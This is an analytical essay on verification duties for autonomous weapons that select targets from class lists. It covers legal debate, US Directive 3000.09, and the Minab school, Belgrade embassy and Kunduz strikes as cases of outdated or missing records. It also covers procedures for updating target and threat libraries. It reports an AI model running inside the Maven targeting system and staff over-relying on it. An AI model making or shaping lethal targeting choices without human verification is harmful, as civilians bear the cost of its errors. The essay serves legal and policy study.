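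How much the machine still has to do depends on the weapon. The Harpy attacks as soon as it matches a radar's signal, so it does not have to keep track of a confirmed target. A camera-guided weapon that chooses among several vehicles has to follow the chosen one until impact. If that vehicle passes behind a barn and a different one comes out, the earlier confirmation does not apply to the second vehicle. Sari also warns that if software adjusts its own profiles or thresholds, it becomes hard to tell whether the machine is applying a person's legal judgement or making a new one.

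### The dispute about the moment of launch

The ICRC holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful, although machines may carry out technical tasks. It reasons that, since nobody intervenes between activation and strike, people must judge every possible strike before they activate the weapon. It concludes that strict limits on targets, area and time are necessary, because otherwise there would be too many possible outcomes to assess.

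Sari's main objection is that nobody can finish verification at activation, because the duty concerns the particular object the weapon will hit. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and a 1958 draft already required attackers to make sure that the objective in question was "duly identified". When a class-list weapon takes off, there is no particular object to identify, so even careful approval cannot fully discharge the duty.

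If that is right, the ICRC's position implies that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, because part of the duty remains after launch, only people may perform it, and no person is involved any more. Some scholars, including Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, accept this conclusion, but the ICRC proposes to ban only some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

Sari avoids the conclusion by rejecting the claim that only people may make legal assessments. Article 57 puts the duty on those who plan or decide upon an attack, but it leaves them free to choose their instruments. A machine that compares a signal with a stored library already gathers information and judges its reliability, so Sari doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks from legal ones. In Sari's view, even the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt does not require a human mind, because a weapon can give effect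 to it by holding fire below a suitable threshold.

The best answer available to the ICRC is that people can judge every object in a set without knowing which one the weapon will pick. An officer who knows that a fenced depot contains only enemy tanks also knows that the next vehicle a weapon finds there will be an enemy tank. The machine merely picks one, as a fuze picks the moment of detonation, and makes no legal determination. In its paper, the ICRC asks people to assess whether the machine's processes are sufficient for a lawful attack, which supports this reading. On this view there is no contradiction, and limits on targets and area make the officer's judgement possible.

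The answer works well for a weapon in deep water or over an empty desert, but less well where civilians share the area. On the invented road, even a list confined to armour produced one false match for every nine true ones, so a commander could not know that every strike would be lawful. The ICRC says that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law, which resembles the absolute duty that the treaty's negotiators rejected. The ICRC could reply that the commander should keep the weapon off that road.

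Sari can respond that, outside places like the fenced depot, the software has to distinguish the tanks from everything else, and that this is a large part of verification whether or not it is called technical. The duty to verify also continues until the strike, while the officer's information dates from the launch.

Sari has the better reading of the text, but the practical difference is smaller than it first appears. A commander who relies on a machine to finish the verification must have good reason, before launch, to believe that it will do so properly in that area, which is close to what the ICRC asks for. Sari's reading can also be more demanding. If a person could confirm the target more reliably than the machine, and involving that person is feasible, the duty to do everything feasible requires it, other things being equal. A commander with a good video link may therefore be legally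 obliged to use it, even for a target type on the list.

The two positions differ on more capable machines. If waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage, Sari would allow a machine to perform all four parts of verification, provided it was good enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. This argument does not limit the weapon to objects that are military by nature, so a machine that could reliably tell which vans were carrying shells could attack them. The ICRC's proposed restriction would forbid this, but the difference matters little for now because engineers have no good way to test such a judgement.

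### Civilian harm after launch

Sari argues that nobody can properly apply the rule of proportionality before the weapon has chosen a target, because both the expected harm and the military advantage depend on what the target is and where it stands. The same is true of the duty to choose, among targets that offer a similar advantage, the one whose attack endangers civilians least. Sari gives commanders three options:

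- **Return the question to a person.** The weapon sends what its sensors have recorded and waits. This slows the attack and needs a working link.
- **Automate the assessment.** Lawyers almost all regard proportionality as one of the hardest rules to apply, and Sari accepts that current AI cannot make the value judgements involved.
- **Disengage when civilians may be affected.** The weapon breaks off as soon as it detects a risk, so nobody has to weigh anything. Sari thinks this would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, and that avoiding all damage to civilian property would be harder than avoiding civilians.

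A person who sees the target's surroundings can also notice things that no designer anticipated, so returning the question to a person is the safest option while communications last. Disengagement works without a link, but the weapon has to recognise the civilians, so it will not break off for a family inside a house or a bus still behind a hill. Disengagement is a useful additional safeguard, but a commander should not count on it when estimating harm.

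The ICRC's approach amounts to a fourth option, which is to judge the worst case before launch. Suppose the most dangerous place in the search area for an enemy radar is next to a farmhouse where five people live. If destroying any one radar during tonight's raid would justify that risk, it would also justify any smaller one. If the worst place is beside a full hospital, the commander has to exclude the hospital's surroundings or abandon the search. Sari would object that the rule does not yet apply, but a commander who has honestly judged the worst case has already accounted for whichever strike occurs.

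The worst case is hard to know because people move. Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar whom Sari cites, considers advance calculation adequate only on planned missions with weapons that do not loiter. That may be too strict for a ten-minute search over a known area, but it is a sensible warning about searches that last for hours.

### A class as a "specific military objective"

Under Article 51(4)(a) of the Protocol, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a "specific military objective". On a strict reading, "enemy air-defence radars in this box" fails this test because it describes a set of objects.

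Judgments from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia give the strict reading some support. Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The appeals judges rejected this and required a case-by-case distinction between military objectives and civilian objects. In the trial of Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. By the same reasoning, a commander whose weapon hit a bus could not defend the strike merely by showing that the bus was inside the approved area and matched an approved profile.

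But these cases did not involve weapons that select an individual object before striking. On a looser reading, an attack has a specific objective once the sensor selects one radar, as long as the profile reliably identifies military objects in that area. The ICRC's paper fits this reading, since it does not treat every attack on a class as indiscriminate. Its examples of indiscriminate attacks are those where civilian objects resemble the target or where the user does not know what else could trigger the weapon.

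The answer also depends on when the attack begins. The ICRC dates it from activation, when no individual radar has been identified, so it has to accept that a well-defined class of objects can be specific enough. If the attack begins only when the weapon selects an object, the attack has a specific objective, but one chosen by software.

The looser reading fits practice better, because navies have long relied on guns that fire automatically at any incoming missile they detect. Even under that reading, the word "tank" alone is not a specific objective, so the commander needs a profile, an area and a time that together leave little else for the weapon to hit.

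### National manuals on approved lists

Three of the military manuals that Sari discusses require verification to continue after a target list is approved. The British manual requires staff to review target lists constantly as information comes in. Its example is an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the formation moves elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, approving a target for the list does not discharge the duty to verify it. Sufficiently current intelligence must support the entry, and forces must keep reassessing it until they attack.

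The Danish manual also calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another. Under the Norwegian manual, soldiers who lose sight of a person they intend to attack must identify that person again.

These rules assume that staff have already found the target. If approval is not sufficient for a headquarters that analysts have studied for months, it is even less sufficient for a radar that nobody has seen. The British example is less of a worry for objects that are military by nature, however, because an air-defence radar does not become civilian when a unit moves out. Assumptions about the area, such as that civilians have left or that only the enemy operates the listed type, are more likely to go out of date. Reassessing a class list mostly means checking those assumptions.

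A weapon that loses a vehicle behind a building should have to match it again before striking, which would be the machine equivalent of the Norwegian rule about losing sight of a target.

### The people who sign

Reviewers assess a weapon before any particular battle. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says that an autonomous weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. This depends partly on the profile, since a profile that does not correspond to a military objective cannot reliably direct the weapon at one. Reviewers can therefore approve a type of weapon with a stated set of profiles, but they cannot know what will be present when and where the weapon is used.

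The targeting board and its legal adviser know more about the operation. In NATO's targeting cycle, they examine a folder on an individual target. For a list of target types, the adviser can advise whether a type qualifies as a military objective by nature and which exceptions to exclude, such as ambulances built on the same hull. The adviser also needs an engineer to explain what the target profile matches.

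The commander decides whether to approve the list. In Sari's account of NATO doctrine, a joint force commander who approves the prioritised target list takes responsibility for the adequacy of the earlier verification. A commander who approves a class list takes responsibility for more, because nobody later confirms the individual target. In dynamic targeting, the officer with engagement authority would at least approve a strike on the object that the sensors had found.

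Approval of a target list does not settle whether the commander acted lawfully. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the appeals judges asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action. A commander who used a list of target classes had no belief about the particular object, so investigators would have to ask instead whether it was reasonable to trust the weapon in that area. They would want to see test results, the threshold, the traffic estimate and the list of known lookalikes. An approval that records these is much better evidence than one that names only the type of target.

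### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 sets out in some detail who must approve an autonomous weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, the January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) set an early September deadline for a new version of the department's 2023 rules, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so any of the 2023 rules may have changed.

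Congress may add its own rules. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but its approval does not make them law.

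The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area that commanders and operators intend, or else stop or request further input from an operator.

Under the directive's glossary, a class list does not make a weapon semi-autonomous. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, but not a type of target, such as a model of tank. A missile fired at a known tank platoon can be semi-autonomous even if it locks on after launch, provided the crew uses tactics that make it likely that only that platoon will be in the seeker's view. A weapon that searches 400 square kilometres for any tank of the same model is autonomous.

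Most autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. These officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to objects that are not targets and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

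Exempt weapons include supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only materiel targets. The directive does not cover mines. A loitering munition sent to hunt radars would normally need both approvals. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region, need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

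### When a new entry needs new tests or a new legal review

Engineers build and test a library of target profiles, from which a commander selects the list for one mission. Choosing two of ten approved profiles is an ordinary use of the weapon, but loading an eleventh changes what the weapon can recognise.

Under the 2023 directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantially", so the need for a new review depends largely on how broadly officials worded the first approval. An approval for "air-defence radars" may cover a new radar model, while an approval for two named models may not. The armed services can ask the department's working group on autonomous weapons whether they need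 a new review.

The threshold for testing is lower, since any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The department must also watch for changes in the environment that call for more tests, which can happen even if the list stays the same, for example when civilians return to a road.

Separately, the armed services must have lawyers review any intended "modification" of an autonomous weapon. The directive does not specify whether a new profile counts as a modification, but it should count if it adds a kind of target that the lawyers have not considered. States that have joined the Protocol face a similar question about when a changed weapon becomes a new one under Article 36. A finding that the weapon can distinguish its targets depends on the profiles that reviewers examined, so it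 is little evidence of how the weapon will perform with a profile added later.

Applied to some invented cases, the American rules would probably work out as follows.

| Change | New senior review | New testing | New legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose fewer types from the approved library | No | No, if the software stays the same | No |
| Add a radar model to a weapon approved for air-defence radars generally | Probably not | Yes, including against similar civilian signals | Yes, if the new profile counts as a modification |
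| Add military trucks to a weapon approved for armour | Yes | Yes, with civilian trucks | Yes |
| Keep the list but move from desert to towns | Yes, if the approval did not cover towns | Yes | Advisable, because the expected use has changed |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the sections on testing and on legal review by the armed services, so those duties appear to remain. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and the same capability would let them add a target type quickly.

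Contractors can also change a library. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Under that rule, a supplier could not send an eleventh profile to weapons in the field as a routine software update.

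## Strikes that followed from outdated or missing list entries

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US military records still listed the building as part of a naval base. Faults in lists also led to two earlier American attacks. In 1999 a bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, whose new address was missing from the targeting databases. In 2015 a gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that was on a no-strike list the crew did not have.

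### The Minab school in US records

The building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled it as part of one. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly created the target coordinates from the DIA's data without checking them against current images.

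Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The new school had blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. It was still less than 100 yards from the naval installation, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that some pupils were children of IRGC officers and others came from local families. Neither the school's location nor its pupils' parentage made it a military objective, although the base was one.

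The label was therefore roughly ten years out of date, but the imagery was newer. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times and others, says the imagery was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. Bloomberg found that a satellite image from 2018 already showed the painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, the military's own imagery was recent enough to show a school, and the fault was that nobody had changed the label.

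One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several times after the analyst's note but never updated the database, according to the Los Angeles Times. A US official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

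### Checks before the strike

According to Just Security, the process probably failed during target development, when American doctrine requires current data and a review of all available intelligence. The legal adviser's review would not have helped if the adviser saw only the DIA's label. Vetting the underlying intelligence is optional in the American system. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone did it.

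The software used to develop targets issued alerts to verify old intelligence again. Three anonymous officials alleged to CNN that senior commanders had bypassed these alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. As described, the alerts were about the age of the intelligence, so a commander who bypassed one would have known that the entry was old but not that the building was a school.

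The no-strike list should have been an independent safeguard. Wes Bryant joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024 as head of a branch that assessed civilian harm. He told the Associated Press that the list was well known at the time to be out of date, and that staff cuts had ended the centre's work on updating it.

### Staff cuts

The Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) records cuts in the centre's staff from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of that September.

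Bloomberg's investigation, published in September 2026, drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter that campaigns against the administration. According to that summary, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, Central Command's team went from ten to one, and no civilian-harm official looked at the Minab site before the strike.

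It is harder to show that the cuts caused the deaths. The wrong label, the analyst's stranded note and the outdated no-strike list all predated the cuts. The DoD Inspector General (2026) also found that the programme for reducing civilian harm had long suffered from slow hiring and weak oversight. By the end of September 2025 the department had not fully met any of the programme's 11 objectives. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian casualties in Iran. The evidence does support the weaker claim that the cuts removed people who might have caught the error.

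### The part played by AI

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. The New York Times (2026) describes a narrower role, in which Claude helped intelligence officers identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

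Officials told the newspaper in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on a common kind of human mistake. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that investigators considered overreliance on AI one of several causes. The two accounts are compatible, because the false label was years older than the software, but some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. If so, people had stopped checking for such problems because they assumed the software did.

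Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Central Command has since had Maven modified to flag such inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, though the software still cannot correct the official databases. No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. Amnesty International USA complained in June that officials had released no information about whether AI played any part in the decision.

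The civilian protection centre had been working on this problem. In the year it lost most of its staff, it built a layer of data about civilians for Maven, to support targeting and other tasks. It also tested an AI assistant with Maven in an army exercise, where staff checked information about civilians in 97% less time, according to the Department of War. The report does not give the assistant's error rate, so it is unclear whether the faster checks were accurate.

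### The number of dead

Early counts came from Iranian officials, and foreign journalists could not reach the site. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, later identified victims by name from independent sources. The counts differ partly because of who was included. The local prosecutor, for example, counted a six-month-old foetus and listed one child as missing because searchers never found a body.

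| Source | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March 2026 | 168 | Reports varied |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April 2026 | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Senators' letter, July 2026 | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | 123 |

The figure of 175 comes from a letter on the U.S. Senate website (2026) demanding the full investigation, and is close to tolls that Iranian officials gave earlier. The counts by the prosecutor and Airwars are better supported because they rest on named individuals. The prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead, although many reports say the school was for girls. The boys and girls had been taught on separate floors.

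Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles struck, and on the time between them. An injured teacher said the second came less than a minute after the first. A Red Crescent doctor said that between the two the principal had moved pupils to a prayer room and telephoned parents, which suggests a longer gap. The interval affects whether anyone could have reassessed the target after the first impact, a question Just Security raises. If the teacher is right, there was almost no time to do so.

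### What the United States has acknowledged

The evidence for American responsibility is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day, fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, and no other country in the war is known to operate the missile. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed the finding to The Washington Post (2026).

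Officials have conceded less in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the Senate in May that an American bomb may have destroyed the school, according to the Miami Herald. Days later he told another committee that the incident "correlated" with an American strike, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. He also said the school stood on an active cruise missile base, which made the investigation "complex", Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported. Iran's foreign ministry called this a "baseless fabrication", according to The Jerusalem Post. Cooper's claim about the base, even if true, does not explain why American records labelled the school building as part of it.

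President Trump first blamed Iran and said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

A general from outside Central Command submitted the investigation in April, and Central Command kept it. CNN's sources said that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the in-depth review that the DIA usually does after a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures going back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that the defence secretary's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The reported findings about staffing and AI therefore rest on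 officials' descriptions of a document that the public had not seen.

Just Security argues that the attack broke the rule of distinction and, separately, the duty to verify, since the school was visible in commercial satellite images. It doubts that the strike was a war crime, because nobody appears to have known that the building was a school. It considers a court-martial for dereliction of duty more realistic, if investigators can tie the failure to update the data to a particular person. It also thinks a commander is unlikely to be criminally responsible without evidence of a specific warning. The alerts CNN described bring the case closer to that standard, but a general warning about old data probably does not meet it.

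### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 others. The CIA had proposed the target, which it believed was the headquarters of a Yugoslav agency that bought and supplied arms. In July, CIA director George Tenet gave the official explanation to the House intelligence committee.

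The embassy had moved in 1996, but American intelligence and military databases still placed it at its old address across the river. Although US diplomats had visited the new building, nobody had entered its location in the databases used to check targets. The real headquarters of the arms agency was about 300 metres from the new embassy.

A CIA officer had the arms agency's street address and tried to find the building by comparing the address with known house numbers on parallel streets. Tenet called the method severely flawed. It can help a person on foot find a general area but is not accurate enough for aiming a bomb. The officer used two local maps and an American one, none of which showed the embassy in the right place.

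The American map used for the embassy bombing dated from 1997, a year after the embassy moved, though Just Security mentions the bombing as a case of reliance on an outdated map. Because the map was newer than the move, just as the pictures of Minab were newer than the change there, a limit on the age of maps would have missed the error.

Staff checked proposed targets against lists of protected sites, which should have caught the error, but the lists had the embassy's old address, so the check produced no warning. Before the strike, an intelligence officer elsewhere doubted that the building was the arms agency's headquarters and raised the matter informally with colleagues, but nobody stopped the mission. Tenet told the committee that the later reviews had missed both the bad method and the missing address, and that database maintenance had suffered because staff had too much work. In 2000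 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

China rejected this explanation. In October 1999 the British newspaper *The Observer* and the Danish newspaper *Politiken* reported, citing unnamed NATO officers, that the attack was deliberate because the embassy was relaying Yugoslav military radio traffic. The American and British governments denied it. A committee advising the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia worked from the official account and recommended against opening a criminal investigation. If the newspapers were right, the bombing is not an example of a strike caused by faulty records.

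### The hospital in Kunduz

The no-strike list correctly included the hospital in Kunduz that an American AC-130 gunship attacked early on 3 October 2015. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, had sent the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan officials again on 29 September. The hospital was full of patients and staff when the gunship opened fire. The attack lasted about half an hour and killed 42 people.

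Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a building about 400 metres away, which the Taliban had seized from the Afghan intelligence service. According to the military investigation, which Central Command published in redacted form in April 2016, the gunship took off more than an hour early to help troops under fire. The crew left without a full briefing or the no-strike data, and a communications failure in flight prevented headquarters from sending the data electronically.

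After a missile threat forced the aircraft to fly further out, the crew entered the right coordinates, but the sensors pointed to an open field. The crew looked for a building that matched the description they had heard by radio, and chose the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer again, its system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target. The American commander on the ground, who authorised the attack, could not see either building.

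Headquarters at Bagram had one more chance to catch the mistake. About a minute before firing, the crew gave headquarters the hospital's coordinates. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there recognised the match. MSF reached an American officer by telephone about 12 minutes into the attack, but headquarters took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

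Central Command found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and concluded that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. MSF disputed that intent was the right test and called for an independent international inquiry, which never took place. It also denied Afghan officials' claims that Taliban fighters had been firing from the hospital.

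### From fixed places to classes of target

Several approvals give much less protection than their number suggests if they all rely on the same record. Suppose four reviewers each catch 90% of wrong entries. If they work from independent sources, only one wrong entry in 10,000 gets past all of them. If they all consult the same database, they may all miss the same entries, and one in ten gets through. The Belgrade reviewers were close to the second situation, as were the Minab reviewers if the reports are correct. The Danish manual's preference for independent intelligence addresses this weakness. At Kunduz, headquarters had an independent record that would have exposed the error but did not check it quickly enough.

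The cases do not show how often such errors happen. Cooper told the Senate that he knew of only one incident of civilian casualties, Minab, in more than 13,600 strikes. An error rate based on those figures would count only the deaths that a commander had linked to American weapons. *The New York Times* had reported damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities, and Cooper attributed only the Minab school to an American strike. A missile strike that destroys an empty warehouse because of an old database entry may never be counted, and outsiders usually do not hear about wrong entries that a reviewer catches in time.

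The cases also involved fixed buildings that people had chosen or approved. A class list contains no addresses, so an outdated label on a building cannot put a school on the list. But planners still use records like these to decide which places to exclude from the search area. If a loitering munition had been searching for radars around the Minab base, planners would have had to exclude the area around the school or count the children in their estimate of harm. They could have done neither while their records showed the school as a naval building. The Kunduz failure could also recur if a crew launched such a weapon in a hurry without loading the latest exclusions.

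## How lists are reviewed, narrowed and widened during a war

American records on the Minab school were wrong because the building had changed use. A class entry such as "T-72 tank" avoids this problem because a tank does not change use. But the entry can still become outdated while looking correct, if the tank's signature or owner changes or the war stops.

An outdated entry on a class list affects every weapon that carries it, wherever that weapon searches, while an outdated entry on a named-target list endangers only one place. But class lists are short, so staff can review each entry far more often than they could if they had to review thousands of buildings.

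The most common error in no-strike lists is a missing site, because clinics move and schools open in borrowed buildings during a war. If a closed clinic stays on the list, the attacker loses at most one possible target. Permission to attack should therefore expire unless somebody renews it, but a site's protection should not expire just because nobody has checked it recently.

### Events that should trigger a review

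Armies often use the tanks they capture, and governments donate types of equipment that the recipient's enemy also uses. In 2022, for example, Slovakia gave Ukraine an S-300 air-defence system, a model Russia also uses. A weapon's sensors cannot reveal a change of owner, so somebody has to tell the people who keep the list. The US Air Force deals with a related problem in the libraries its aircraft use to recognise radars. The Department of the Air Force's manual for updating these libraries, *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), assigns one intelligence squadron to keep data on American systems sold to other countries.

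The same difficulty arises when an ally or a neutral state already operates the listed model. Greece, a NATO member, has S-300s. If such a state joins the coalition or moves its forces near the search area, staff should review the entry before the next launch.

New radar modes cause a different kind of failure. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, describes radars that can generate previously unrecorded signals and switch rapidly between them. A weapon that matches signals to a library will miss such a radar, but this harms only the attacker. If engineers loosen the profile to catch the new signals, it might also match civilian transmitters and put civilians at risk, because some modern radars use digital techniques that make them hard to distinguish from commercial communications systems.

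A ceasefire removes the reason for the whole list because it stops the operation that made destroying the targets advantageous, even though targets such as the enemy's radars are still military by nature. If fighting resumes, the commander should review the old list before reactivating it, because civilians may have returned to the search area and either army may have acquired new equipment.

After a credible report of a wrongful strike, staff should suspend the entry on every weapon until they know the cause. If the weapon mistook a harvester for a tank, the profile is faulty and other weapons may repeat the error. If it hit a tank in a museum, the excluded areas were incomplete. If it hit a captured tank in friendly hands, the assumption about who operates the type was wrong. Such reports may come from outside the armed forces, as MSF's calls about Kunduz did, so whoever answers must be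 able to reach the person responsible for the list at once.

### One entry through a review

The best-documented model for such a review is the updating of threat libraries in electronic warfare. A radar warning receiver on a fighter compares incoming signals with a library of known radars, much as the Harpy does, and warns the pilot of a match. The US Air Force updates these libraries in four stages: it detects a change, works out the effect on its own equipment, reprograms the equipment and delivers the new data to units.

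Suppose a patrol aircraft records a signal that may be a new mode of an air-defence radar on a loitering munition's class list. The radar's entry needs one named officer who must act on the report. Otherwise the report can go unaddressed, like the analyst's note about the Minab school. The Air Force reduces this risk by having each wing appoint a main and an alternate contact and give the reprogramming centre their 24-hour contact details.

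The owner then looks at the evidence and judges its age by when it was collected rather than when the file was last opened. In the Minab strike, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. In the Air Force's system, a specialist squadron runs software that flags signals outside the known limits, and intelligence analysts judge whether the radar has really changed. Aircrews can also request an update if their equipment performs badly or their surroundings change.

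Each entry should also have an expiry date. If nobody renews the entry, the weapon stops attacking that type of target, so a forgotten renewal limits what the commander can attack rather than endangering civilians. The right period depends on how long the assumptions behind the entry are likely to hold. An approval for a night raid can expire in the morning, while one for submarines in a closed sea might last for weeks. Staff might renew entries without checking them, so renewal should require evidence newer than the previous approval.

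The owner should suspend the entry while analysts examine the new signal if there is serious doubt about what the profile matches. When a threat library is flawed, the reprogramming centre tells units how the change affects their equipment and recommends interim tactics. Crews may keep flying with the flawed library, since an imperfect warning is usually better than none. But a flawed library in an autonomous weapon can cause the weapon to kill people who have nothing to do with the radar.

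If the signal is genuine, engineers change the profile and test it. They have to check it against civilian transmitters and friendly radars as well as the enemy's, so the Air Force collects data on commercial, American and other foreign systems alongside data on adversaries. Engineers must also check that the change has not damaged the other profiles. *F-35 Lightning II*, an assessment by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, records 17 deficiency reports in the 2025 financial year on one version of the aircraft's software. Many of the reports were about functions that had worked in earlier versions, which the office considers a sign of inadequate testing. The reports covered flight software rather than a threat library, but a new radar profile could similarly disrupt an old one. A change that adds a new kind of target may also need a new legal review.

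Under the Air Force manual, engineers test changes in the laboratory, but emergency changes to threat data go to units before anyone checks that they work with the equipment ground crews use to load and test them. Skipping that check is a reasonable risk for a warning receiver in wartime. For a weapon, it is easier to justify when the change deletes a target type than when it adds one.

Next, units load the new version. The Air Force's implementation message authorises units to load new software but does not order them to, and commanders make the final decision. Aircraft assigned to training and testing get the update when it does not disrupt their work. Units must report what they have loaded within 72 hours of finishing. If an update removes a target type from an autonomous weapon, the headquarters should order units to load it and forbid them to launch any weapon that still has the old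 version.

The last task is to make sure no old versions of the list remain. Munitions may be in crates, on ships or with a unit that has moved, and technicians may have the old file on a laptop. A count by serial number would show which weapons still need the update. The launcher could also check each weapon's list version and block firing if it is out of date.

Paper and database copies cause the same problem for named targets. In the process that Defense One (2026) describes, planners turn the target database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for air units. If an analyst later removes a building from the database, the order may still contain it, so somebody has to trace every plan and order that used the deleted entry.

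### Published times for updating threat libraries

The Air Force manual sets a goal of releasing an emergency change within 24 hours and an urgent one within 72 hours. Both periods start only after analysts have validated the need for the change. For routine changes, the 51st Fighter Wing in South Korea allows up to 120 days from the notice of a new version to install it on all the wing's affected aircraft and equipment.

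The whole process takes much longer. In research finished in 2021, Vedula and colleagues asked the people who do the work how long each step takes, rather than timing the steps themselves. The table gives some of their answers.

| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse a signal | Immediately or within an hour | 1 to 4 days | 3 months |
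| Assemble intelligence on the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write new threat data | Within a week | 6 months | Never, for lack of intelligence |
| Test an update for the F-16 | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Load an update | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

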